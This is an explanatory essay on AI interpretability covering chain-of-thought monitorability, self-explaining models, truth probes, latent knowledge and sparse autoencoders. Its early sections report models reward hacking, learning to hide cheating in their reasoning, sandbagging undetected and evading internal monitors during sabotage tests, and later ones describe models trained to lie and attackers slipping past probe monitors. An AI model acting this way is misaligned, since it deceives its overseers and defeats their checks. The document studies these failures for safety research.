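Suppose a problem needs 50 steps, each of which depends on the one before and takes at least one layer. GPT-2 Small has twelve layers, so it can complete at most twelve steps in one pass and needs at least five passes. It has to write an intermediate result into the text and read it back at least four times, which makes the chain of thought part of the computation. People may still be unable to read those results, since a model could in principle write them in a code of its own.

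A long chain of thought can improve a model's answers even if the model doesn't use what the words say. Pfau and colleagues added meaningless filler, such as rows of dots, and got models to solve problems they had previously failed. Extra tokens give a model more positions at which to compute in parallel. But dots chosen in advance can't carry a result from the last layer back to the first, so they shouldn't help with 50 steps that have to happen in order. Whether a model relies on the content of its chain of thought therefore depends on the task, and researchers need to test it task by task.

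Reading a model's written reasoning has already exposed misbehaviour. Baker and colleagues found models in training that were reward hacking (scoring well by cheating instead of doing the task) and wrote about it in their reasoning. When the team penalised models for reasoning that a monitor flagged, the models learned to cheat while writing harmless-looking text. Developers can therefore lose this evidence by training against it.

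An unfaithful explanation can still help someone check an answer. A medical model might copy a diagnosis from similar cases in its training data and justify it with textbook medicine. A doctor can compare that justification with the patient's symptoms, but can't use it to predict which patients the model is likely to misdiagnose, because that depends on which cases the model copies.

Some critics consider faithfulness too strict a standard because people rationalise too. Barez and colleagues reply that in critical matters others can check a person's account against documents, and that it is acceptable to inspect a model's activations but not a person's thoughts. They also point out that training can separate a model's written reasoning from its real objectives, deliberately or by accident. This last reply is the most persuasive because Baker and colleagues observed such a separation.

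### What has changed in the newest models

The argument from hard problems weakens as models can do more without writing out their reasoning. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for the model reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that an observer is less able to detect misbehaviour by reading its chain of thought. Astra is less likely to include incriminating information there. It can deliberately underperform in a test without being noticed, and it sometimes evades OpenAI's internal monitors when testers ask it to carry out sabotage.

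According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the model's system card (the developer's report on its tests) describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability across most output lengths. Astra also has more control than Sol over how it writes its reasoning. The trade publication Forkast reports scores for this ability of 60.9% for Astra and 16.1% for Sol.

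These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, so they show what it can do, not what it usually does. OpenAI has found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. The company infers that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning, as we would expect from the argument from hard problems.

A technique called recurrent depth could raise that limit by running some of a model's layers repeatedly before the model writes a token. Forkast reports that Astra uses it. If GPT-2 Small ran all twelve layers four times per token, it could complete 48 dependent steps in one pass, so it would need to write one intermediate result for the 50-step problem instead of four. OpenAI maintains that recurrent depth has little or nothing to do with the fall in monitorability, but the technique does allow a model to do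 more reasoning without writing text.

Lower monitorability also makes a drop in flagged misbehaviour harder to interpret. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. A flag requires both misbehaviour and a monitor that notices it, so the number of flags would also halve if Astra misbehaved as often as Sol but the monitor noticed it only half as often. The improvement is probably real, because Astra respects security boundaries better in other OpenAI tests and monitors can look at actions as well as reasoning, but we can't tell how large it is from the flags alone.

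The same problem affects attempts to count how often a model thinks about being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports on "verbalized metagaming", which is reasoning in the chain of thought about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI revised this section to emphasise that the measure covers only what the model writes. If a model can keep such thoughts out of its text, the count may fall even though the model recognises tests just as often.

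### Training a model to describe itself

Developers could also try to train models to report on themselves more accurately. Tanneru and colleagues penalised models for explanations that were inconsistent with their behaviour. This partly worked, but on complex problems the models often went back to plausible but wrong explanations. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) took a more direct approach. They ran experiments on a model, recorded the results, and trained a copy of the model to state them in words.

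The target is the model under study, and the explainer is the model that describes it. The target stays fixed while the explainer learns. As in ordinary training, the algorithm lowers the average of −log *p*, but here *p* is the probability the explainer assigns to a correct description of the target.

The explainer learned to answer three kinds of question. The first was what sort of text activates a given direction in the target's activations. To ask this, the team inserted the direction into the explainer as if it were a token, and the explainer might reply "city names".

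For the second kind, the team replaced an activation in the sentence "Paris is the capital of" with the corresponding one from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer had to predict whether the target's next word would change, and to what. For the third kind, the target received a multiple-choice question with a hint such as "Hint: A", and the explainer had to predict what would happen to the answer without the hint. The team balanced the data so the answer changed about half the time.

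Explainers could do well on these questions just by learning how language models generally behave. To check this, Li and colleagues trained a different model on the same data. The table shows how often each explainer got the whole prediction right when the target was Qwen3-8B.

| Explainer | Replaced activations | Removed hints |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
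| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Without the training, Qwen3-8B predicted only 8.6% of the time that a hint would make a difference. Training had a large effect, and Qwen's explanations of itself were better than Llama's on both tasks.

Li and colleagues attribute this advantage to privileged access, meaning a model can use its own internals in ways that an outsider can't. But the hint results may have a simpler explanation. A copy of Qwen can predict what Qwen would answer without the hint by answering the question itself. It will tend to make the same mistakes as the original, while Llama makes different ones. The copy would therefore have an advantage even if it couldn't observe its own processing. Researchers disagree about introspection in language models for much the same reason, since a model that predicts itself well may be observing its internals or may only have learned patterns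 that an outsider could also learn.

The questions about directions are a better test, because the explainer receives a piece of the target's activations and no text to answer. A second model scored how closely each description matched an existing label, from 0 to 100. The trained copy of the target, Llama-3.1-8B, scored 76.2 and Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. The gap was much wider for whole activations, which the explainers had not seen in training. On a measure of how well the descriptions predicted the target's activity, the copy scored 49.7 and Qwen 21.1. Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger model, scored at most 33.8.

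But Llama-3-8B, an earlier model from the same family, did as well as the copy, scoring 77.0 and 49.3. The advantage apparently comes from having similar activations, which a closely related model also has. The team found that explainers more similar to the target tended to give better descriptions. The 70B model's score on whole activations rose from 12.6 to 33.8 after the team trained a conversion between its activations and the target's.

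The method is useful even if the copy's advantage comes only from its similarity to the original model. With 0.8% of the training data, the copy of Llama-3.1-8B reached 71% to 89% of its final scores, while Qwen reached 24% to 66%. Labelled examples take a lot of work to produce, so developers could label a few directions and train a copy to describe the rest.

None of this makes a model's ordinary chain of thought more faithful. The explainer answers set questions about a separate, frozen model, and it gets about one in six predictions wrong even on the hints. Its training answers come from other interpretability methods and include those methods' errors. On one measure, the explainer's descriptions of directions scored slightly higher than the labels it had learned from, 45.1 against 43.3, because some of the labels were poor. When a description and a label disagree, someone still has to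 check the frozen model's activations to find out which is right.

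## Probing: what activations encode and what the model uses

Researchers can look for information in a model's activations without asking the model to describe it. They usually train a probe, a small classifier that takes the activations as input and predicts some property of the text, such as whether a statement is true. A successful probe shows that the activations contain enough information to predict the property, at least on the examples tested. It does not show that the model uses this information, and many mistakes with probes come from assuming that it does.

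### Fitting a linear probe

To build a truth probe, a researcher collects true and false statements, runs the model on each, and saves one activation per statement, often from a middle layer at the last token. Call the activation *h* and the label *y*, which is 1 for true and 0 for false. A linear probe has a list of weights *w*, one for each number in the activation, and a constant *b*. It computes

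P(true) = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>).

An algorithm adjusts *w* and *b* to lower the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the probe gives to the correct label. A small penalty usually keeps *w* from growing too large. The language model stays fixed. The researcher then tests the probe on statements not used for fitting.

Suppose activations had only two numbers. Two true statements have the activations (2, 3) and (3, 2), and two false ones have (0, 1) and (1, 0). With a suitable penalty, the fit is *w* = (1, 1) and *b* = −3. The probe then gives both true statements a probability of 0.88 and both false ones 0.12. On four new statements it might do less well:

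| New statement | Activation | *w* · *h* + *b* | P(true) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True | (4, 1) | 2 | 0.88 |
| True | (1, 3) | 1 | 0.73 |
| False | (2, 1.5) | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| False | (1, 1) | −1 | 0.27 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the probe gets one of the four statements wrong, so its accuracy is 75%. But both true statements score higher than both false ones, so a cut-off of 0.7 would separate them. Many studies therefore report the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. The AUROC is 1 in this example. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a value below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank false statements above true ones.

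A simpler method takes the average activation for the true statements and subtracts the average for the false ones. In the example this gives (2.5, 2.5) − (0.5, 0.5) = (2, 2), which points in the same direction as *w*. In real models the two methods can give quite different directions.

### When the probe does the work

A probe is itself a trained model, so it may learn the task instead of finding the answer in the activations. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model encodes parts of speech. If the activation at "dog" only identifies the word, a powerful enough probe can memorise that "dog" is a noun.

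Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and kept that tag for every occurrence of the word. A language model has no reason to encode these random tags, so a probe can learn them only by memorising. The difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on this control task is its selectivity. They tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018:

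| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| The same network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes have similar accuracy on the real tags. But the largest could memorise nearly any tags, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Even the linear probe learned 71.2% of the random tags, so using a simple probe reduces the problem without removing it. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change their order. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second gave higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0).

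Researchers still use control tasks and adapt them to the shortcuts a probe might use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether an activation from a chain of thought will lead to a correct answer when researchers insert it into another run. Activations from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting the position. The control therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes outperformed this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in another.

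The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property. This seems too strong, because comparing against random labels only tests for memorising. A selective probe may still have found something else that tends to accompany the property in the data.

### A signal for the next word

Some researchers have used probes to argue that a model settles on its answer well before it finishes its chain of thought. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested whether such a probe might only be detecting the next word. They gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several candidate answers. Its written reasoning often named a wrong candidate before the right one, and they fitted two probes to the activation just before the wrong candidate's name.

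One probe identified the name the model was about to write 96.6% of the time, against a baseline of 23.4%. The other identified the model's final answer only 22.1% of the time, against a baseline of 18.6%. The final answer became easy to identify only when the model was about to write it. Accuracy was 18.2% sixteen tokens before the answer first appeared in the conclusion and 85.7% one token before. A researcher who tested only that last position would get a high score for identifying the model's "decision", though the probe may only have identified the next name to be written.

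Han and colleagues found the reverse on multiple-choice exam questions, where the final answer was much easier to read from Qwen3-8B's activations than the next candidate the model would mention. The model, the task and the type of probe all differed from the first experiment, so we can't tell which difference explains the reversal.

### Information that the model may not use

Even when a probe has found the right property, the model may not rely on it. Economists have found that people take more risks after a loss on paper than after one they have settled. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) asked whether a small model, Gemma 3 4B, represents this difference. From 756 pairs of prompts, they computed a direction in the model's activations that also separated open (unsettled) accounts from closed ones in new prompts. They then steered the model by adding multiples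 of this direction to its activations while it chose how much to bet. The median change in its bets and in its appetite for risk was zero at every strength they tried.

This null result could mean that the model ignores the distinction when it bets, or that steering along this direction does little to change how the model represents the distinction. When the team asked the model directly whether an account was open or closed, steering raised the share it called closed only from 14.0% to 19.8%, which makes the second explanation hard to dismiss.

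Instead of adding a direction, researchers can take one away. Elazar and colleagues introduced this test in 2021 under the name amnesic probing. To remove what a probe with weights *w* has found, they replace each activation *h* with

*h*′ = *h* − (*w* · *h* / *w* · *w*) *w*.

In the two-dimensional example, *w* = (1, 1). For the true statement at (3, 2), *w* · *h* is 5 and *w* · *w* is 2, so the formula subtracts 2.5 from each coordinate and gives (0.5, −0.5). The false statement at (1, 0) moves to the same point. The other true and false statements both move to (−0.5, 0.5), so no probe could now distinguish the true statements from the false ones.

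Activations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and after researchers remove the direction a probe found, a new probe can often find the same property along another. They therefore keep removing directions until no linear probe succeeds. Then they let the model continue from the altered activations and compare how much its predictions worsen with the effect of removing the same number of random directions. Elazar and colleagues found that a probe's accuracy did not reliably indicate how much the model needed the property. The test can mislead if the removal leaves traces of the property that the model can still use, or if it destroys other information as well.

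Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) applied a removal test to a truth probe in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They instructed Gemma-2-9B to answer incorrectly when it judged factual statements. The probe still separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. Removing the probe's whole direction at one layer changed the model's answer on 18.1% of statements, so the direction did affect its answers.

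To find out which parts of the direction mattered, the team then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of features from a learned list of 16,384. They ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe, and again by how strongly a small change in each would affect the choice between "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, although chance alone would give fewer than one.

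Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped up to 27% of the answers. Removing the same number of features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The contrast was weaker in a stricter test, which used half the statements to choose 28 features and the other half to measure the effect of removing them. In that test, the three kinds of removal flipped 12.2%, 8.5% and 1.0% of the answers, respectively.

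In a run with 800 statements, removing the features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, while accuracy fell from 40.3% to 33.0%, so the removal did not make the model honest. The probe still helped to find features that affect the answers. When Tiwari and colleagues also considered how active each feature was, the 16 they selected flipped 17.6% of the answers, compared with 6.1% for the 16 most closely aligned with the probe. A probe's weights alone are evidently a poor guide to what the model uses.

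A probe can find information in a model before the model starts to use it. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) tested this in Pythia, a family of models whose developers published copies saved during training, across six sizes, eight points in training and four types of task. By step 1,000 of 143,000, probes could identify the answer with an AUROC of at least 0.990 in every model. At that step, the largest model's own scores for its answers were near chance, with an AUROC of 0.524, and they reached 0.909 only at the end of training.

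Xun also steered the models along the probe's direction and compared the effect with that of random directions. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model size and training step, the effects were indistinguishable. In four cases early in training, steering pushed the model away from the correct answer, and in one case it helped. About two of the 48 would cross the threshold by chance, so these exceptions may not mean much.

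The conclusion that probes are better for reading a model's activations than for steering its behavior fits the other studies, but this experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. For the two largest models, the measurement noise was roughly twice the largest effect measured in the study, so steering may have had effects too small to detect. And a probe that works almost perfectly on a barely trained model may be detecting the wording of the prompt rather than anything the model has computed.

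### What the labels cannot settle

A truth probe needs labels, and people can supply them only for questions they can answer. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, Alignment Research Center, 2021) describes what can go wrong when developers rely on the probe for harder questions.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives the example of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and people choose the plans whose predicted video looks good. Some plans would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look fine. To predict the video correctly, the AI must in some sense represent the tampering. Developers want to train a reporter, a component that takes the AI's internal state as input and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

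Developers can train the reporter on simple cases where people are sure what happened. At least two kinds of reporter would answer perfectly in this training. A direct translator converts the AI's own picture of events into an answer. A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer.

| What happened | Direct translator | Human simulator | Human label |
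| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diamond safe and visible | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Diamond gone, empty pedestal visible | No | No | No |
| Diamond gone, tampered camera shows it | No | Yes | No reliable label |

Only the first two rows can appear in the training data, so both reporters get the same score, and more examples of the same kind won't change that. If the people who write the labels make a mistake, training will favour the human simulator, which will make the same mistake. Christiano and colleagues claim only that the labels don't rule out a human simulator, not that training would usually produce one.

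A linear probe has the same problem whenever the truth coincides with something else in its training data, such as what the model is about to say. To test this, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained Bob (*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, 2023). In an addition task, Bob's rule was to add one to the first digit of the correct sum, so the model would accept 21 + 43 = 74 and reject 21 + 43 = 64. The team made 96 of these models, one for each combination of eight base models and 12 datasets.

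"Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models" studies models finetuned to make systematic errors when the prompt contains the name "Bob" and to answer correctly when it contains "Alice". The paper trains probes on Alice prompts, where the truth and the model's answer agree, and tests them on Bob prompts, where the two often differ. A probe that followed the model's answer would repeat the errors on Bob prompts, but probes in the middle layers usually followed the truth. The best method recovered 89% of the difference in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts.

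In a harder test, the team fitted probes only on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest. The best method reached an AUROC of 0.79. For comparison, a probe trained to predict Bob's answers scored 0.53, and one trained on correct labels scored 0.87 on Alice's hard questions. The share of the difference recovered is

(0.79 − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53) ≈ 0.76,

or 75% before rounding.

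These results are encouraging, but in later layers some probes switched to following the model's answer. Contrast-consistent search, a method that needs almost no labels, looks for a direction that gives a statement and its negation probabilities adding up to 1. Its probes rarely made this switch, but they performed worse overall. The method recovered 54% of the difference when Mallen and colleagues fitted it on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when they fitted it on all the data, as its inventors intended. The models were also small, and they had learned Bob's simple errors in a brief final stage of training. A model that had spent its whole training predicting what people believe might be harder to probe.

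More recently, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One model replied as though the user was a woman, but denied knowing this when asked. In every setting, the best technique was to write the opening words of the model's reply and let it continue, which often revealed the information without any use of activations. *MechELK* (2026), which combines several methods that examine a model's internals, reports finding latent knowledge in 78.3% of cases where a model's output was wrong or evasive.

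### A truth probe that ranks every lie backwards

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that a truth probe can fail on a lying model because of the labels, even when the model has neither hidden the truth nor stopped representing it. In the study's game, the prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report it correctly to an ally and report the opposite to a rival.

Suppose an activation consisted of two numbers, the secret bit and the answer the game prescribes. With an ally the two are always equal, so the activations are (0, 0) and (1, 1). A probe with weights (1, 0) measures the secret bit and a probe with weights (0, 1) measures the prescribed answer, and both predict the secret bit perfectly on these examples. With a rival the two numbers always differ, so the activations are (0, 1) and (1, 0). The first probe still ranks them correctly by the secret bit,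 with an AUROC of 1, but the second ranks them backwards, with an AUROC of 0.

The experiment produced nearly this result. Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B until it lied to rivals every time. A truth probe fitted only on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, averaged over three training runs. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations. The activations still encoded the truth, but the first probe was fitted on labels that did not separate the truth from the answer the model was trained to give.

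Refitting a probe for each new condition can mislead in a similar way. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 variants of its instructions and fitted a new probe on the ally conversations for each. On the rival conversations, the AUROC of these probes ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, which would suggest that some instructions changed how the model represented the truth. But a single probe, fitted once and kept fixed, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 across all the variants. For one variant, the new probe scored 0.080 and the fixed one 0.986, although both had scored perfectly on the ally conversations.

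Fitting a probe on both kinds of conversation requires labelled examples of the model lying, which developers may not have if they have not yet caught it lying. It also gave the second probe about twice as much data. A more serious limitation is that the prompt states the secret bit, so the probe may only be finding a copy of it. When a model had to infer the bit by comparing two numbers, a probe's score stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000. This suggests that probes can also find inferred facts, but no model lied reliably in that version of the game.

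Although this direction revealed the truth well, steering the reward-trained Gemma along it made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful.

### The clinical triage study

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) appears to show a large gap between what a model represents and what it says. Qwen 2.5 7B received 400 patient messages and case descriptions, and a panel of physicians judged that 144 of them contained a hazard. The model reported the hazard in 65 of the 144 (45.1%), while a linear probe on its activations separated hazardous cases from harmless ones with an AUROC of 98.2%.

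The team subtracts the model's detection rate from the probe's AUROC and describes a gap of 53 percentage points between knowledge and action, but the two metrics measure different things. In terms of accuracy, the probe classified 96% of the cases correctly and the model 70%. The probe was also trained on several hundred cases labeled by the physicians, while the model had only a short instruction.

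Part of the remaining gap comes from how the team scored the model's replies. They searched for phrases such as "call your doctor" and missed replies that told a care coordinator to contact the patient's doctor. A better search raised the detection rate from 45.1% to 72.9%.

The data may also have made the probe's task easier. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real messages from patients. Labelling every physician-written case hazardous would give an AUROC of 0.83 without any medical knowledge. The probe did much better, but some of its success may come from recognising writing style. Consistent with this, a probe on the earliest layer, before the model had done much processing, already scored 0.96.

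Basu and colleagues then tried to use internal information to correct the errors. Three of their four methods changed Qwen's activations. The fourth used Steerling-8B, a model that Guide Labs built to pass information through named concepts that people can adjust.

| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adjusting hazard concepts in Steerling-8B | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
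| Raising 20 hazard features of a sparse autoencoder | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Activation patching along a correction direction, strongest setting | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Steering towards activations from detected hazards, strongest setting | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Adjusting random concepts in Steerling corrected 26 of the 85 missed hazards and lost 29 of the 47 correct detections, so choosing relevant concepts made no clear difference. The lack of any effect in the second row may be partly due to a weak autoencoder, which the team had to train on only these 400 cases. Steering worked best, but it left 76% of the missed hazards uncorrected. At a lower strength, it did no better than steering in a random direction.

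These failures show that a developer who can detect a likely error from activations may still have no reliable way to make the model correct it. The model may still use information about hazards, since each method changed the activations in one particular way and a different intervention might work better. Basu and colleagues suggest a more modest use for probes, flagging risky cases for a person to review.

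### Probes as monitors

A monitor only needs a signal that reliably accompanies the model's behaviour in the situations where developers use the monitor, even if that signal doesn't cause the behaviour. A smoke detector, for example, responds to smoke, which accompanies fire but doesn't cause it.

Google DeepMind has used probes this way in Gemini, its main language model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The usual alternative is to have a second language model read every request, which can double the cost of running the service. A probe reuses activations that the first model has already computed. The best probes classified requests about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro did when prompted to classify the same ones, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

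Combining the probe with a language model gave a lower error rate than using either alone, though the margins of error were wide. The combined system uses the probe's classification when its score is very high or very low, and sends the remaining requests, only about 8% of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Simple probes did poorly on long inputs because they average their scores over all tokens. Suppose a prompt has 10,000 tokens, of which 10 consecutive ones are clearly harmful and score 5 each, while the rest score −1. The average is about −0.99, so the probe doesn't flag the prompt. One of the new designs averages over short windows of ten tokens and takes the highest result, here 5. Such changes let Kramár and colleagues handle long prompts without the expense of training on them.

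*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes probes that score each token during the forward pass that produces it, so a system can intervene before the model finishes a harmful answer. This is practical only if developers build the probes into the software that runs the model. Cyberattacks are also harder to detect accurately than many other harms, because defenders of computer systems often ask the same questions as attackers.

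Monitoring by correlation is weak when someone tries to break the correlation. Kramár and colleagues report that their improvements did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt their prompts to get past the monitor. A probe's score on ordinary traffic is therefore a poor guide to its performance against such attackers.

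## Breaking activations into features

A probe can only find a property that someone has thought to look for and label. Researchers have therefore tried to split whole activations into parts, called features, and then work out what each one stands for.

### Why one neuron can respond to several concepts

Neurons are the obvious parts to start with. The feed-forward network in each layer of GPT-2 Small contains 3,072 of them. Each neuron computes a single number from the residual stream, multiplies a fixed vector by that number, and adds the result back to the stream. If every neuron stood for one concept, researchers could tell which concepts a model was using by checking which neurons were active.

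Many neurons seem to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) describes a neuron in Inception v1, an early image-recognition model, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network with more features than dimensions stores them in overlapping directions.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers and the model needs three features, for cats, cars and tax law. It can place their directions 120° apart:

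cat = (1, 0), car = (−0.5, 0.87), tax law = (−0.5, −0.87).

To read a feature, a later part of the network multiplies each number in the activation by the matching number in the feature's direction, adds up the products, and replaces the sum with 0 if it is negative.

| Features present | Activation | Cat reading | Car reading | Tax law reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cat | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
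| Cat and car | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With three features stored in two numbers, a feature that appears alone is recovered exactly, two that appear together are each recovered at half strength, and all three together cancel out. This loses little if features are rare. If each is present 5% of the time, independently of the others, two or more coincide in only about 5% of the activations that contain any feature at all. But a researcher who looks only at the first number will see 1 for cats and −0.5 for both cars and tax law, and may well conclude that it has no particular meaning.

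A network with more dimensions can fit many more directions that barely overlap. The explainer *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes a very small model that Anthropic trained to represent 400 features with 30 neurons.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If superposition is right, researchers need to recover the directions without knowing them in advance. A sparse autoencoder attempts this by rewriting each activation *h* as

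*h* ≈ *b* + Σ *f*<sub>*i*</sub> *d*<sub>*i*</sub>,

where *b* is a fixed vector, each *d*<sub>*i*</sub> is a learned direction of length 1, and *f*<sub>*i*</sub> says how strongly feature *i* is present. The strengths are never negative, and most of them should be 0 for any one activation. The list of directions is usually much longer than the activation. Training runs the language model on a large amount of text, saves its activations, and adjusts the autoencoder to lower the average of

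‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ Σ *f*<sub>*i*</sub>,

where *ĥ* is the reconstruction. The first term is the squared error, and the second charges a price λ for using features.

The penalty is necessary because a long list of features allows many exact reconstructions of the same activation. In the example above, (1, 0) is one unit of cat, but also two units of cat plus one each of car and tax law. Both reconstructions have an error of 0. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 for the first and 0.4 for the second, so training favours the first.

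The penalty on feature strength also makes the autoencoder underestimate every feature, even if its directions are perfectly correct. If it gives the cat feature a strength of 0.95 instead of 1, the squared error is 0.0025 and the penalty is 0.095, for a total of 0.0975. That is slightly lower than the total of 0.1 for the exact answer. Some later designs drop the penalty and keep a fixed number of the strongest features.

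Anthropic extracted features this way from a one-layer transformer in 2023 and from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, in 2024. The autoencoder only numbers its features, so they have to be labeled separately. Goodfire's *understanding and steering llama 3* describes an automated pipeline that labeled the features of an autoencoder trained on Llama-3-8B. In such pipelines, a language model usually reads the passages in which a feature is most active and proposes a description. A second model then uses only that description to predict where the feature will be active in new text.

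A label can pass this test and still poorly describe what the feature does, because the test covers only the texts that activate the feature. Researchers therefore also raise or lower *f*<sub>*i*</sub> during a run to see whether the model's output changes as the label suggests. A label based only on the strongest examples can also be too narrow, because most of a feature's activity may be much weaker.

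### What the reconstruction leaves out

Subtracting the reconstruction from the activation gives a remainder, *h* − *ĥ*, which no feature on the list accounts for. Researchers express its size as a share of the variation in the activations:

unexplained share = average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² / average of ‖*h* − *m*‖²,

where *m* is the mean activation. If the squared error averages 15 and the squared distance from the mean averages 100, the autoencoder leaves 15% unexplained.

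The 15% of variation that the features miss is a valuable measure of what researchers don't know, and few other methods provide one. The measure is only partial, because researchers may understand the other 85% no better. If half of that 85% comes from features that nobody can describe, researchers can describe only 42.5% of the variation.

The part of an activation that an autoencoder fails to reconstruct can also affect the model's predictions more than its size suggests. Researchers measure this effect by replacing the activation with its reconstruction, letting the run continue, and checking how much worse the model predicts text. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting one state-of-the-art autoencoder at one layer usually cut a model's performance to that of a model trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the computation. Autoencoders may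 have improved since then, but following features through a whole network requires inserting them at several layers, which can reduce performance further.

Papers often reported the damage from replacing an activation with an autoencoder's reconstruction in a way that made it look small. Suppose a model's loss, its average −log *p*, is 2.0, and 1.7 of that is unavoidable because text is partly unpredictable. The avoidable part halves whenever developers train with 100 times as much computation. An autoencoder that raises the loss to 2.15 increases the avoidable part from 0.3 to 0.45, the same as in a model trained with about a fifteenth of the computation. A common score instead compares the loss with the loss when researchers replace the activation with zeros. If that loss is 12, the autoencoder has "recovered" (12 − 2.15) / (12 − 2.0) = 98.5% of the performance.

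Leo Gao, who also works on autoencoders, basically agreed with Bushnaq and called the numbers from this comparison misleadingly big. Besides the loss, Gao wanted to measure whether people can state exactly when a feature will be active. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind agreed too, but pointed out that the conversion into computation needs a scaling curve that is hard to get right. Nanda guessed at the time that autoencoders could be useful anyway.

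Averages also barely reflect rare features, which may matter most for safety. If a feature appears in one token per million and accounts for a tenth of the variation there, an autoencoder that misses it completely leaves only an extra 0.00001% of the total variation unexplained. Bushnaq similarly argues that an autoencoder might capture only half of a model's features, or a tenth of them, and raise the loss by just a small fraction of a unit.

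### Disappointing results on practical tasks

In March 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind announced that they were giving sparse autoencoders lower priority as part of a wider change of strategy. They had tried using the autoencoders' features to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, and ordinary linear probes did better. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) cites the announcement in arguing that the attempt to reverse-engineer AI systems has failed because it rests on a flawed assumption.

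Steering produced a similar dispute. *AxBench: Steering LLMs? Even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders* reports that sparse autoencoders lost to simple methods on a benchmark. A reply, *Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders can outperform simple baselines*, reports that they can win. These findings could both be true, since the result may depend on how someone chooses and uses the features.

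These results, and the failure of a weak autoencoder in the clinical triage study, don't justify a conclusion as broad as the one in AI Frontiers. A probe for harmful intent learns from labelled examples of harmful intent, while an autoencoder learns its features without labels, so it would be surprising if the autoencoder detected harmful intent better. The fairer test is whether the autoencoder finds concepts that nobody had labelled, which a benchmark of known concepts can't measure. Still, anyone who already knows what to look for and has examples of it should probably train a probe.

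### Features of the activations and features of the model

A more basic objection is that an autoencoder learns only from saved activations, not from what the model does with them next. It can therefore find patterns that exist in the activations but play no part in the model's computation.

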